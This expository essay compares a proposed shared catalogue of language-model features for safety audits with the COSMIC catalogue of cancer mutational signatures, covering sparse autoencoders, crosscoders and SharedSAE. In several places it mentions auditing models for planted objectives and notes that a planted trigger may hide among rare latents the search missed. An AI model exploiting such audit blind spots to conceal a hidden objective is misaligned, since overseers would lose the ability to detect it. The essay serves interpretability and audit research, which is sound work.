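# A shared catalogue of AI model features for safety audits, and the precedent of mutational signatures

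## Mutational signatures, model features and what a catalogue contains

A catalogue of model features would be a public, versioned reference set of the patterns that form inside language models as they process text, with a name, description and supporting evidence for each. Safety auditors, who examine models for hidden or harmful tendencies, do not yet have such a catalogue; the closest are research prototypes from 2026. Cancer researchers have had a comparable catalogue for more than ten years. It lists mutational signatures, which are the characteristic mixes of mutations that tobacco smoke, sunlight, faulty DNA repair and other processes leave in DNA. COSMIC, the Catalogue Of Somatic Mutations In Cancer, publishes the standard collection. A laboratory that sequences a new tumour can compare its mutations with the COSMIC entries instead of working out the signatures from scratch.

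An auditor examining a new language model has no such shortcut. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few active items in a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, is a candidate feature, meaning a pattern that may stand for one concept or function. But SAEs ordinarily learn a separate dictionary for each model, as *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) notes, so latent 4,021 in one dictionary has no relation to latent 4,021 in another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. The auditor has to repeat all three steps for each new dictionary.

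Training SAEs and describing their latents takes considerable work. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains millions of latents that need automated description. For the benchmark in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) to train a conventional SAE for each new target, a step that comes before any labelling.

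Comparison is arguably the harder problem. Suppose, as Wu and Che do, that a new model refuses requests unevenly across social groups. An auditor wants to know whether this behavior is common to language models, common to the model's family, or peculiar to this model, possibly because of a planted objective. Each diagnosis calls for a different fix, but the auditor can't compare two models entry by entry when each has its own private dictionary. A crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary over several layers or models, helps with a pair of models, but a pairwise crosscoder needs retraining to include a third.

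### How a tumour becomes a list of counts

Every cell picks up mutations over a lifetime. The simplest kind is the single-base substitution, in which one of the four DNA bases (A, C, G and T) replaces another. Twelve such changes are possible. But C always pairs with G, and A with T, so a change from C to T on one strand of DNA is also a change from G to A on the other, and sequencing does not always show which base was damaged. Geneticists therefore describe each substitution by the pyrimidine (C or T) in the original pair, which leaves six types: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G.

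The neighbouring bases matter too, because many processes strike only in certain surroundings. SBS1, the first substitution signature in COSMIC's numbering, is a good example. *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer* attributes it to a chemically modified cytosine, 5-methylcytosine, which can lose an amino group and turn into thymine. In human DNA this modified base sits mostly just before a G, so the resulting C>T mutations pile up there. To capture such preferences, the standard scheme records the base on each side of the mutation, with four possibilities on the left and four on the right:

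6 substitution types × 4 left neighbours × 4 right neighbours = 96 channels

Each tumour is now represented by a list of 96 counts. The number 96 is a convention, and finer schemes exist. *Identification and Validation of a Previously Missed Mutational Signature in Colorectal Cancer* mentions one with 288 channels, which also accounts for how the mutation lies relative to genes, and one with 1,536, which records two neighbouring bases on each side of the mutation. Other kinds of mutation have their own schemes, such as 78 channels for doublet substitutions and 83 for small insertions and deletions. A shared catalogue needs a scheme that everyone can use, with channels that mean the same thing across tumour types and locations.

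A mutational signature is a probability distribution over these channels. If a process had caused 1,000 mutations, its signature gives the share one would expect in each of the 96 places. Several processes have usually been at work in any one tumour, and their mutations lie on top of one another, so nobody observes a signature on its own in an ordinary tumour. Researchers recover signatures with nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), which splits a table of counts into two smaller tables:

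X ≈ W H

X has a row for each channel and a column for each tumour. W has a row for each channel and a column for each signature, and each column sums to 1. H has a row for each signature and a column for each tumour. Its entries, called exposures, are the number of mutations in a tumour attributed to a signature. No entry in W or H may be negative, which is appropriate because mutational processes only add mutations.

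A toy version with four channels, two signatures and one tumour looks like this:

| Channel | Signature A | Signature B | Tumour: 100 mutations from A, 50 from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70 + 5 = 75 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

A laboratory sees only the totals 75, 15, 20 and 40. If it already has signatures A and B from a catalogue, it can find their exposures, a and b, with simple algebra. Channels 1 and 4 give 0.7a + 0.1b = 75 and 0.1a + 0.6b = 40, so a = 100 and b = 50. These values also fit channels 2 and 3. Explaining a new sample with entries already in the catalogue is called refitting.

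Extraction, or learning the signatures themselves from data, is much harder. It is impossible from this one tumour, because a single signature with the profile 0.5, 0.1, 0.13 and 0.27 and an exposure of 150 would fit just as well, up to rounding. Separating A and B requires a collection of tumours that mix them in different proportions, and the collection has to be large because real data are noisy. Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer*, extracted 67 substitution signatures from 23,829 samples containing almost 80 million substitutions. They judged 49 of the signatures likely to be biological. Sequencing errors and faults in analysis also leave regular patterns in the counts, and NMF cannot distinguish these from patterns caused by carcinogens.

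In the study's core set of whole genomes, the rebuilt profiles closely matched the observed ones, with a median cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same shape. Tumours in this set most often had three signatures. *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, a more recent study of 16 cancer types, also found 67 substitution signatures, three of them not previously catalogued.

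### How an activation becomes a list of features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. At each layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers called activations, for every token. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole model, with each layer adding to it. In the models Wu and Che studied, which have seven to nine billion parameters, this vector has 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates.

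Single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property that Sharkey and colleagues call polysemanticity. This caused problems for early interpretability research, which roughly assumed that each coordinate, or each neuron, stands for one thing. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are also polysemantic.

The leading explanation combines two hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, sets out both as the basis for its work. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and a direction generally involves many coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular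 directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another, which a model can tolerate as long as only a few are in use at any moment. If both hypotheses are right, single coordinates will always show a jumble of concepts, and researchers need to find the directions instead.

An SAE attempts this in two stages. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength fᵢ for every latent i in the dictionary:

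fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The strengths together form the sparse code, sparse because nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

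loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on each active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Many newer SAEs, including the one that Ognev and colleagues build on, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each token, a rule known as TopK.

For a toy case in the same layout as the tumour, take an activation with four coordinates, (3, 1, 3, 1), and a dictionary of six latents. The first four latents each point along one coordinate. The other two spread over all four:

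| Coordinate | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | Activation: 4 × latent 5, 2 × latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The first four latents, at strengths 3, 1, 3 and 1, would rebuild the activation just as exactly. But because all six directions have length 1, the second term of the loss is 8λ for that solution and only 6λ for the one in the table, so training favours the one in the table. An encoder can also produce the table's solution. If its weights equal the six directions, the raw scores are 3, 1, 3, 1, 4 and 2. An offset of −3 on each of the first four latents lowers their scores to zero or below, leaving the code (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 2).

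With many activations as the columns of X, the decoder equation again has the form X ≈ W H, apart from the constant b. The decoder directions replace the signatures, and the codes replace the exposures. The codes, like exposures, are never negative. Unlike a mutational signature, a decoder direction can have negative coordinates, such as the two in latent 6.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby landmarks. Another, in the smallest, responds to transport infrastructure from ferries to wormholes. The largest dictionary contains less than its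 size suggests, because about 65% of its latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Each dictionary accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor would have no entries to describe the residual, the part a dictionary fails to reconstruct, which held up to 35% of the variance.

### What one entry holds

The current release of the COSMIC signatures is version 3.6, from May 2026. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026) presents it as a reference set of high-confidence signatures chosen by experts, not as a complete or final set. Each signature has its own page with a fixed set of fields, and the page for the tobacco signature, COSMIC's *SBS4* (2026), is among the most detailed.

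The entry begins with the profile, a bar chart of the 96 channels. There is a version for each of five reference genomes (two human, two mouse and one rat), because the three-base sequences occur at different rates in different genomes. The entry then gives the proposed cause. For SBS4 this is tobacco smoking, because the profile resembles the mutations seen in experimental systems exposed to tobacco carcinogens such as benzo[a]pyrene. A comment adds that many cancers caused by smoking do not show SBS4, and that cancers linked to chewing tobacco show a different signature, SBS29.

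The evidence table that follows lists the study that first identified the signature, the kinds of sequencing, software and laboratories that have detected it, and the experimental support, which for SBS4 includes a mouse study from 2015. The tissue distribution shows how many mutations per million bases the signature accounts for in each cancer type, with one dot per tumour, and leaves out tumours that the catalogue reconstructs poorly. Other fields link SBS4 to the tobacco signatures for other mutation classes and chart where in the genome its mutations fall. The page also gives the profile's cosine similarity to the previous version, 0.94, so users of the older profile can judge how much it has changed.

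COSMIC's *SBS40b* (2026) is a much thinner entry, with its proposed cause listed as unknown. Its evidence table records that no experiment supports the signature and no additional study has replicated it. The entry does give a tissue (clear cell kidney cancer) and a correlation with markers of reduced kidney function, and it notes that SBS40b is one of three signatures into which COSMIC split an older one, SBS40. COSMIC can accept a pattern as real, name it and let people search for it in new tumours long before anyone can explain it. This is probably the most useful precedent here for model features, since many latents will also lack an explanation. COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures* also lists suspected sequencing artefacts under a separate heading, so that laboratories can recognise them.

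A feature entry could have nearly the same fields, and Wu and Che have already filled in some of them. The first of their two atlases is a dictionary learned jointly from a reference panel of four models. A language model described record 60332 as covering phishing, tracking, rumour-spreading and other deceptive or harmful requests. The record also lists the text snippets that activate the latent most strongly, including a request for a phishing email to steal passwords. It has a support score for each model instead of a tissue distribution. The score is the logarithm of the length of the model's direction for the latent, relative to the median length of that model's directions. The scores are 0.74 for OLMo, 0.59 for Llama, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.13 for Qwen, with 0.49 for Mistral, which was added after training.

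Qwen scores between 0.12 and 0.15 on all four records that Wu and Che print from this atlas, including one about robots and machines. Its low score on phishing therefore reflects how Qwen scores in this atlas generally, and an auditor can learn little from it about whether Qwen represents phishing. COSMIC handles a similar problem by showing only well-reconstructed tumours, and a feature catalogue would need some equivalent.

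The remaining fields have no counterpart in the record. Wu and Che stress that the description is a hypothesis, so an evidence table would have to list the tests it has passed. These would check whether other training runs and other models yield the same feature, whether the description predicts activity on new text, and whether strengthening or removing the feature changes the model's output in the expected way. Wu and Che ask for some of this evidence in their template for audit reports, but they attach it to a finding about one model rather than to the feature. An entry would also need links to features that tend to fire together with it, a record of earlier versions, and a statement of scope. COSMIC barely needs a statement of scope, but a feature comes from a particular layer of particular models reading a particular body of text, and nobody could look for it again without those details.

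### Where the parallel strains

The profile is the hardest field to define for model features. Two laboratories that have each extracted a mutational signature can compute the cosine similarity between their sets of 96 numbers, because channel 12 means the same thing in both. Coordinate 12 of Llama's residual stream doesn't correspond to coordinate 12 of Gemma's, and the two vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Models also divide text into tokens differently and run at different activation scales, as Ognev and colleagues point out, so even aligning the inputs takes work. A feature's profile therefore has to be a set of directions, one for each model, linked by something outside any single model, such as the texts that activate the feature.

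The unit of analysis also differs. In the equation X ≈ W H, each column of X is a tumour, and a new patient adds a column with the same 96 rows. In the SAE version, each column is a token, and a new model adds a new table with its own rows. Refitting cannot begin until somebody has worked out how those rows relate to the catalogue.

Estimates of the number of substitution signatures range from the 49 that Alexandrov and colleagues accepted to the 99 or more in *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer*. COSMIC's labels now reach *SBS108*, but this is not a count of signatures, because those that split take letter suffixes and suspected artefacts are numbered too. On any estimate, there are about as many signatures as channels, or fewer. With 49 signatures and 96 channels, a tumour supplies more equations than unknown exposures, and the counts determine those exposures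 as long as the signatures are sufficiently distinct. Wu and Che have 65,536 latents for at most 4,096 coordinates, which gives at least sixteen unknowns for every equation. Without a further constraint there are infinitely many exact solutions, and only the sparsity requirement selects one.

Finally, a signature reflects a cause outside the data. An experimenter can apply the chemical benzo[a]pyrene to cells and see whether SBS4 appears. A model learns a feature because it helps to predict text, and no external substance corresponds to it. However, an experimenter can add a feature's direction to a running model and see the effect within seconds, while no one can alter the smoking history behind a tumour.

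| | Mutational signatures | Model features |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 96 channels, the same for every tumour | Private to each model, and different in number |
| What a new case brings | One more column of counts | A new table with its own rows |
| Entries and dimensions | Roughly 50 to 100 signatures in 96 channels | 65,536 latents in 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions (Wu and Che) |
| Active at once | Most often three in a tumour | Up to a few hundred on a token |
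| What an entry stands for | A physical process, such as damage from tobacco smoke | A function that the model learned in training |

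## Learning one set of features from several models

Models can differ greatly in their coordinates, activation scale and tokens, a problem that did not arise in genomics. Of the four small models that Ognev and colleagues work with, three have activations with 2,048 coordinates, while Google's Gemma 3 has 1,152. Typical activation lengths differ between the models by three orders of magnitude. One tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9".

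Researchers get around this by treating two latents as the same feature if they fire on the same words. Some methods match latents between dictionaries that have already been trained, and others build the matching into training.

### Matching finished dictionaries

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through pairs of models that already had SAEs. They recorded how strongly each SAE latent fired on each token, then matched each latent in one model's SAE to the latent in the other's whose activity correlated with it most. The method requires the text to be split into identical tokens for both models, so they compared models that share a tokenizer. Most of these were closely related, such as two sizes of Gemma 2, or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

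Some latents have no counterpart in the other model, so even their best partner may be a poor match. Lan and colleagues therefore dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their five strongest tokens. For the main results, they also removed cases where several latents had the same partner. They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged similarly in both models. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), calculates the distances between all the latents within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. The models don't need common coordinates because RSA compares only these distances. They found high similarity between middle layers, using randomly paired latents as the baseline.

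That result covers only the pairs that survived the filters. A catalogue would also need a separate, single-model entry for each unpaired latent. Ognev and colleagues repeated the matching across four model families, after aligning the text to account for different tokenizers. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was only about 0.43, even though several latents could share the same match, which inflates the figure. Some of the mismatch comes from SAE training itself, because two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts reached only 0.77.

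### Training one dictionary for all the models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed building the matching into the training. A crosscoder computes a single code from all the activations at once:

f = ReLU(Σₘ Eₘ xₘ + c)

Here xₘ is the activation of model m (or of layer m, within one model) and Eₘ holds its encoder weights. Each model has its own decoder Dₘ, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common code as x̂ₘ = Dₘ f + bₘ. Training minimises

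loss = Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dₘᵢ‖

where dₘᵢ is the direction that latent i has in model m. The second term penalises a latent for the length of its direction in every model, so training shortens any direction that does little to rebuild a model's activations. Someone comparing two models can then use the lengths to see which latents they share.

Lindsey and colleagues did most of their testing on the layers of a single 18-layer model. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss. They called their comparison of different models very preliminary, and they could not explain many of the features it produced. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend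 to fire often and on unrelated things. This is a problem for an auditor, who would look for a planted objective among these features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, using a variant that reserves some latents for each model.

The sum inside f is a drawback for a catalogue because it makes the code depend on every model. An auditor would have to run the whole reference panel to read the features of any one model in it.

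*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the code, and every model's decoder must reconstruct that model's activation from it. Each encoder therefore learns to produce a code that works without input from the others. *SPARC* (2025) makes the models use the same latents on the same input by adding up their codes and keeping the k latents with the largest totals. It also trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. But SPARC first scales every activation to length 1, which discards the overall strength of the model's response to a token.

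Both methods came from work on images or mixed media. Ognev and colleagues trained them on language models and let one model at a time choose the latents. In this setup, universal SAEs explained 76% of the variance in the activations and SPARC explained 61%. SPARC's average includes Gemma, for which it explained only 25%.

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues published their own method, SharedSAE, in September 2026. It gives four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) a common dictionary of 32,768 latents, 128 of which are active at a time. A base model has had no further training to follow instructions.

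The first step is to align the text. An alignment program, which extends a two-model algorithm by Jiralerspong and Bricken, reads the four models' token sequences side by side. It closes a window if the next tokens spell the same text, and otherwise keeps lengthening whichever window has the shortest text until all four match. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of its window, by which point the model has processed all the text in the window. In a sample of four million windows from English educational web pages, 93% closed after one token per model. Nine of 11,505 chunks of text failed to align fully. Seven of these contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, so failures would probably be more common in a multilingual collection.

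Each model then has its own encoder into the dictionary:

aₘ = ReLU(Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ)

The code aₘ gives a strength for each of the 32,768 latents. The selection rule ties the numbering together across models by producing one set I of active latents for all four:

- I = TopKₖ( Σₘ aₘ / (‖aₘ‖ + ε) ), in half of the training steps
- I = TopKₖ( aᵤ ), with one model u drawn at random, in the other half

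TopKₖ picks the k largest entries, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the first case, dividing each code by its length gives every model a vote of the same size. A toy case with two models, three latents and k = 1 shows why this is necessary:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of model A (length 500) | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| Code of model B (length 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
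| Sum of raw codes | 300.8 | 0.6 | **400** |
| Sum of normalised codes | **0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4** | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |

The raw sum selects latent 3, which is inactive in model B, while the normalised sum selects latent 1, which is active in both models. In an earlier, smaller training run with raw codes, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total vote. Normalising brought each model's share to about a quarter. The training loss was the same either way, so the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

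Single-model voting prepares the dictionary for audits, since an auditor will normally run only one model. In the same smaller set-up, the features selected using Gemma alone explained 73% of the variance in its activations with single-model voting, compared with 16% without it.

Each model's decoder now rebuilds its activation from its own code, after setting every latent outside I to zero. The models share the selection but keep their own strengths. Finally, each code has to rebuild the other models' activations. To get from Llama to Gemma, for instance, the method multiplies Llama's code by a factor that brings it to the length of Gemma's, then passes it through Gemma's decoder. If x̂ₘ→ₙ is the estimate of model n's activation from model m's code, and N is the number of models, the loss is

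loss = (1/N) Σₘ E(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + λ/(N(N − 1)) Σₘ≠ₙ E(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ) + A/32

Here E(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² is the relative error, λ is 1, and A is a standard extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The middle term is the cross-reconstruction. When Ognev and colleagues removed it, each model's code still reconstructed that model's activations almost as well, but it explained only 4% of the variance in another model's activations, down from 60%.

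### What the four models turned out to share

Sharing makes reconstruction only slightly worse. When each model selected latents on its own, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance, or 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by dedicated SAEs, which serve one model each. Ognev and colleagues also put the rebuilt activations back into the running models and measured next-word prediction. On a scale where 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a constant average activation and 1 means no damage, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and dedicated SAEs 0.963. The shared dictionary has as many parameters as four dedicated SAEs, so any saving has to come from describing the latents once instead of four times.

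Whether that saving is real depends on how closely the latents correspond across models. The table shows the main results when latents are selected separately for each model. The last column shows how many of the 50 text positions where a latent activates most strongly are the same in two models.

| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation of a latent between models | Strongest positions in common, of 50 |
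|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | 83% | 0.43 | 13.5 |
| Crosscoder | 57% | – | – |
| Universal SAE | 76% | 0.00 | 28 |
| SPARC | 61% | 0.00 | 0 |
| SharedSAE | 80% | 0.79 | 31.5 |

SharedSAE's correlation is 1.8 times that of the matched dictionaries. SPARC's median correlations of zero overstate the disagreement between its models, which agree on a core of about 7,600 latents. When each model selects latents alone, Gemma uses 7,719 and OLMo uses 31,097, so the median comes mostly from rare latents that Gemma never selects.

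Ognev and colleagues test whether the models select the same latents, whether the latents' strengths correlate, and whether the latents mean the same thing in each model. They acknowledge that training directly rewards the first two. SPARC shows how a high correlation can mislead. Its correlation is 0.94 when all four models vote together, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90, but drops to zero when they select separately. Selecting separately doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the encoders learned under the same loss. In the smaller set-up, removing the cross-reconstruction term lowered SharedSAE's correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, so that term accounts for some, but far from all, of the agreement.

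Ognev and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the selection rule. They used the RSA measure described above to compare how the decoder directions lie relative to one another in each model. The score was 0.31, against 0.00 for shuffled pairs. This agreement is real but much weaker than the correlations in the table.

Shared meaning is the most informative of the three tests because training never rewards it directly. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model write one label for each, and scored the labels in all four models. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs reached their threshold for a clear label. Dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so the low rate is probably due to automated labelling or to SAEs in general. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. This average is somewhat inflated because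 it includes the models in which the labels had already passed.

In a separate test, a labeller described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's activations, without seeing the other models' labels. All four descriptions matched for 88 of the latents. The latents came from a pool chosen mostly for broad use and high correlation, so descriptions of a random sample would probably match less often.

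Agreement between models is weaker on what the latents do. Ognev and colleagues gave each labelled latent an input score, for how well it tracks something in the text, and an output score, for how well it drives what the model writes. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. They also strengthened 12 latents in each model while it wrote. A latent for geological strata moved the text toward its topic in all four models, while detectors for month names and citation years had no effect at any strength. An auditor could therefore use a description from one model as a guide to when a latent fires in another, but would have to retest the latent's effects.

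These results come from base models with one to two billion parameters processing English text, at a single layer about 85% of the way through each model. The method may also tend to miss features specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that respond in only one of the four models and confirmed 24 (0.07% of the dictionary), 21 of them in Gemma. The search did not cover the rarest latents, and a planted trigger might well be among them.

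### Separating shared from private features

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, make explicit room for private features. Their objection to universal SAEs and SPARC is that only the numbering of the latents is common, while each model still keeps its own direction for every latent. Their November 2026 method first projects all activations to a common number of dimensions with fixed random maps. A single encoder then turns each projected activation x′ₘ into a code zₘ, and two dictionaries rebuild it:

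x′ₘ ≈ (g ⊙ zₘ) D + ((1 − g) ⊙ zₘ) Pₘ

D is the shared dictionary and Pₘ is the private dictionary of model m. The gate g holds a learned number between 0 and 1 for each latent, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A gate value of 1 assigns the latent entirely to the shared dictionary, and a value of 0 assigns it entirely to the private one. The loss has four parts: the total reconstruction error, the error of the shared part alone, a penalty for differences between the models' shared codes, and a penalty on gate values other than 0 or 1.

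Shared features would suit a catalogue because each would have one profile, much like a mutational signature with its 96 numbers. On three vision models, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance and both dictionaries together 60%, compared with 71% for ordinary SAEs. The private dictionaries alone explained only 11%. This doesn't show that the models have little private content, because the second part of the loss pushes content into the shared dictionary. Zhu and Luo found that the division between shared and private content is sensitive to the weight of the gate penalty, and they offer no principle for choosing that weight. They have not tested the method on language models.

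### One SAE over a common interface

*One Adapter Pair per Model*, from August 2026, aligns the models before learning a dictionary of features. Each model gets a pair of linear adapters, one into and one out of a common space of 3,072 dimensions. The adapters are trained to reconstruct each model's own activations, translate between models, and place the same text at nearby points. The space is dense, meaning that all of its coordinates are in use at once, so it contains no features yet. An ordinary SAE with 32,768 latents then learns the features from four models' points in this space, without labels showing which model each point came from.

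Two models given the same text share about 24 of their 32 active latents. Their overlap is 0.59 to 0.61, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Pairs of models under SharedSAE share about 78 of 128, but the models, layers and code sizes differ too much for a fair comparison.

The shared SAE here degrades the models' predictions more than SharedSAE does. When its reconstruction replaces the original activation, next-word prediction loss rises by 0.19 to 0.35 nats (the natural-log unit of that loss) in the four source models, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for SAEs trained separately for each model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* also reports that the shared SAE is 96% to 99% as useful as the separate SAEs, but this figure uses an activation of all zeros as its baseline, which is easy to beat.

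The common space can also be used with tools other than SAEs. Simple classifiers for refusal, toxicity and seven other properties worked about as well on the common space as on each model's own activations.

Before training, the researchers fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B, and checked whether it could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time and were excluded. Ognev and colleagues did fit a smaller Gemma 3 model into their dictionary, so models may fail this test more because a linear map is too simple than because they lack shared features. But auditors cannot choose which models need auditing, so a catalogue that excluded more than half of the candidates would be of limited use.

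### The dispute over convergence

Exclusions like these would become rarer over time if all capable models were heading toward the same internal representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training data or type of input.

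The best-known evidence compares language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each item, one finds the k nearest images according to the vision model (the set A) and the k nearest captions according to the language model (the set B). The score is the overlap:

s = |A ∩ B| / k

With k = 10 and three neighbours in common, s is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that the average score rises as language models get better. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that the trend appears only with this kind of measure, and that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

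*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two sources of inflated similarity scores. The score that two unrelated networks would get by chance depends on their width, and taking the best match among many pairs of layers favours deeper networks. After a correction based on randomly shuffled pairs, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Agreement about near neighbours remained, and the paper proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to these neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that applying the correction to the maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they regard the question as open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that, without a stricter criterion for what a representation is about, the hypothesis could count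 spurious correlation as shared content.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also challenge the agreement about neighbours. Among 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection, so two models can share neighbours simply because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make. Both models group cars together but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. The upward trend also levelled off for recent language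 models when they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

This criticism applies mainly to comparisons between images and text. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of models that take the same type of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. The fine ordering of items within a category was also very similar across six language models given captions, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Text-only models are therefore the most favourable case for a shared catalogue, and the evidence against convergence has little bearing on them.

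But similar geometry doesn't guarantee a common list of features. Two models can arrange texts similarly while their SAEs divide that arrangement into different latents, which would explain why matching dictionaries after training works so poorly. Ognev and colleagues treat the convergence hypothesis as background and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

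## Whether repeated analyses find the same entries

Even with a single model, a laboratory may get different entries if it repeats an analysis of the same data and changes only the random starting values. An entry that depends on those values is weak evidence about the tumour or the model, so a catalogue's curators have to check which entries recur when the analysis is repeated. The cause of this variation is well understood in genomics.

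### Why NMF has more than one answer

We can add a second tumour to the earlier toy example, with 50 mutations from signature A and 100 from signature B. The table also lists another pair of signatures, A′ and B′.

| Channel | A | B | A′ | B′ | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 20 | 25 |
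| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.475 | 40 | 65 |

With A and B, the exposures are 100 and 50 in tumour 1, and 50 and 100 in tumour 2. With A′ and B′, they are 125 and 25 in tumour 1, and 25 and 125 in tumour 2. Both pairs reproduce every count exactly. For example, the count in channel 1 of tumour 1 is 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 75 with A and B, and 0.55 × 125 + 0.25 × 25 = 75 with A′ and B′. More tumours would not show which pair is correct if all of them mixed A and B in proportions between 3:1 and 1:3, because A′ and B′ would fit those too.

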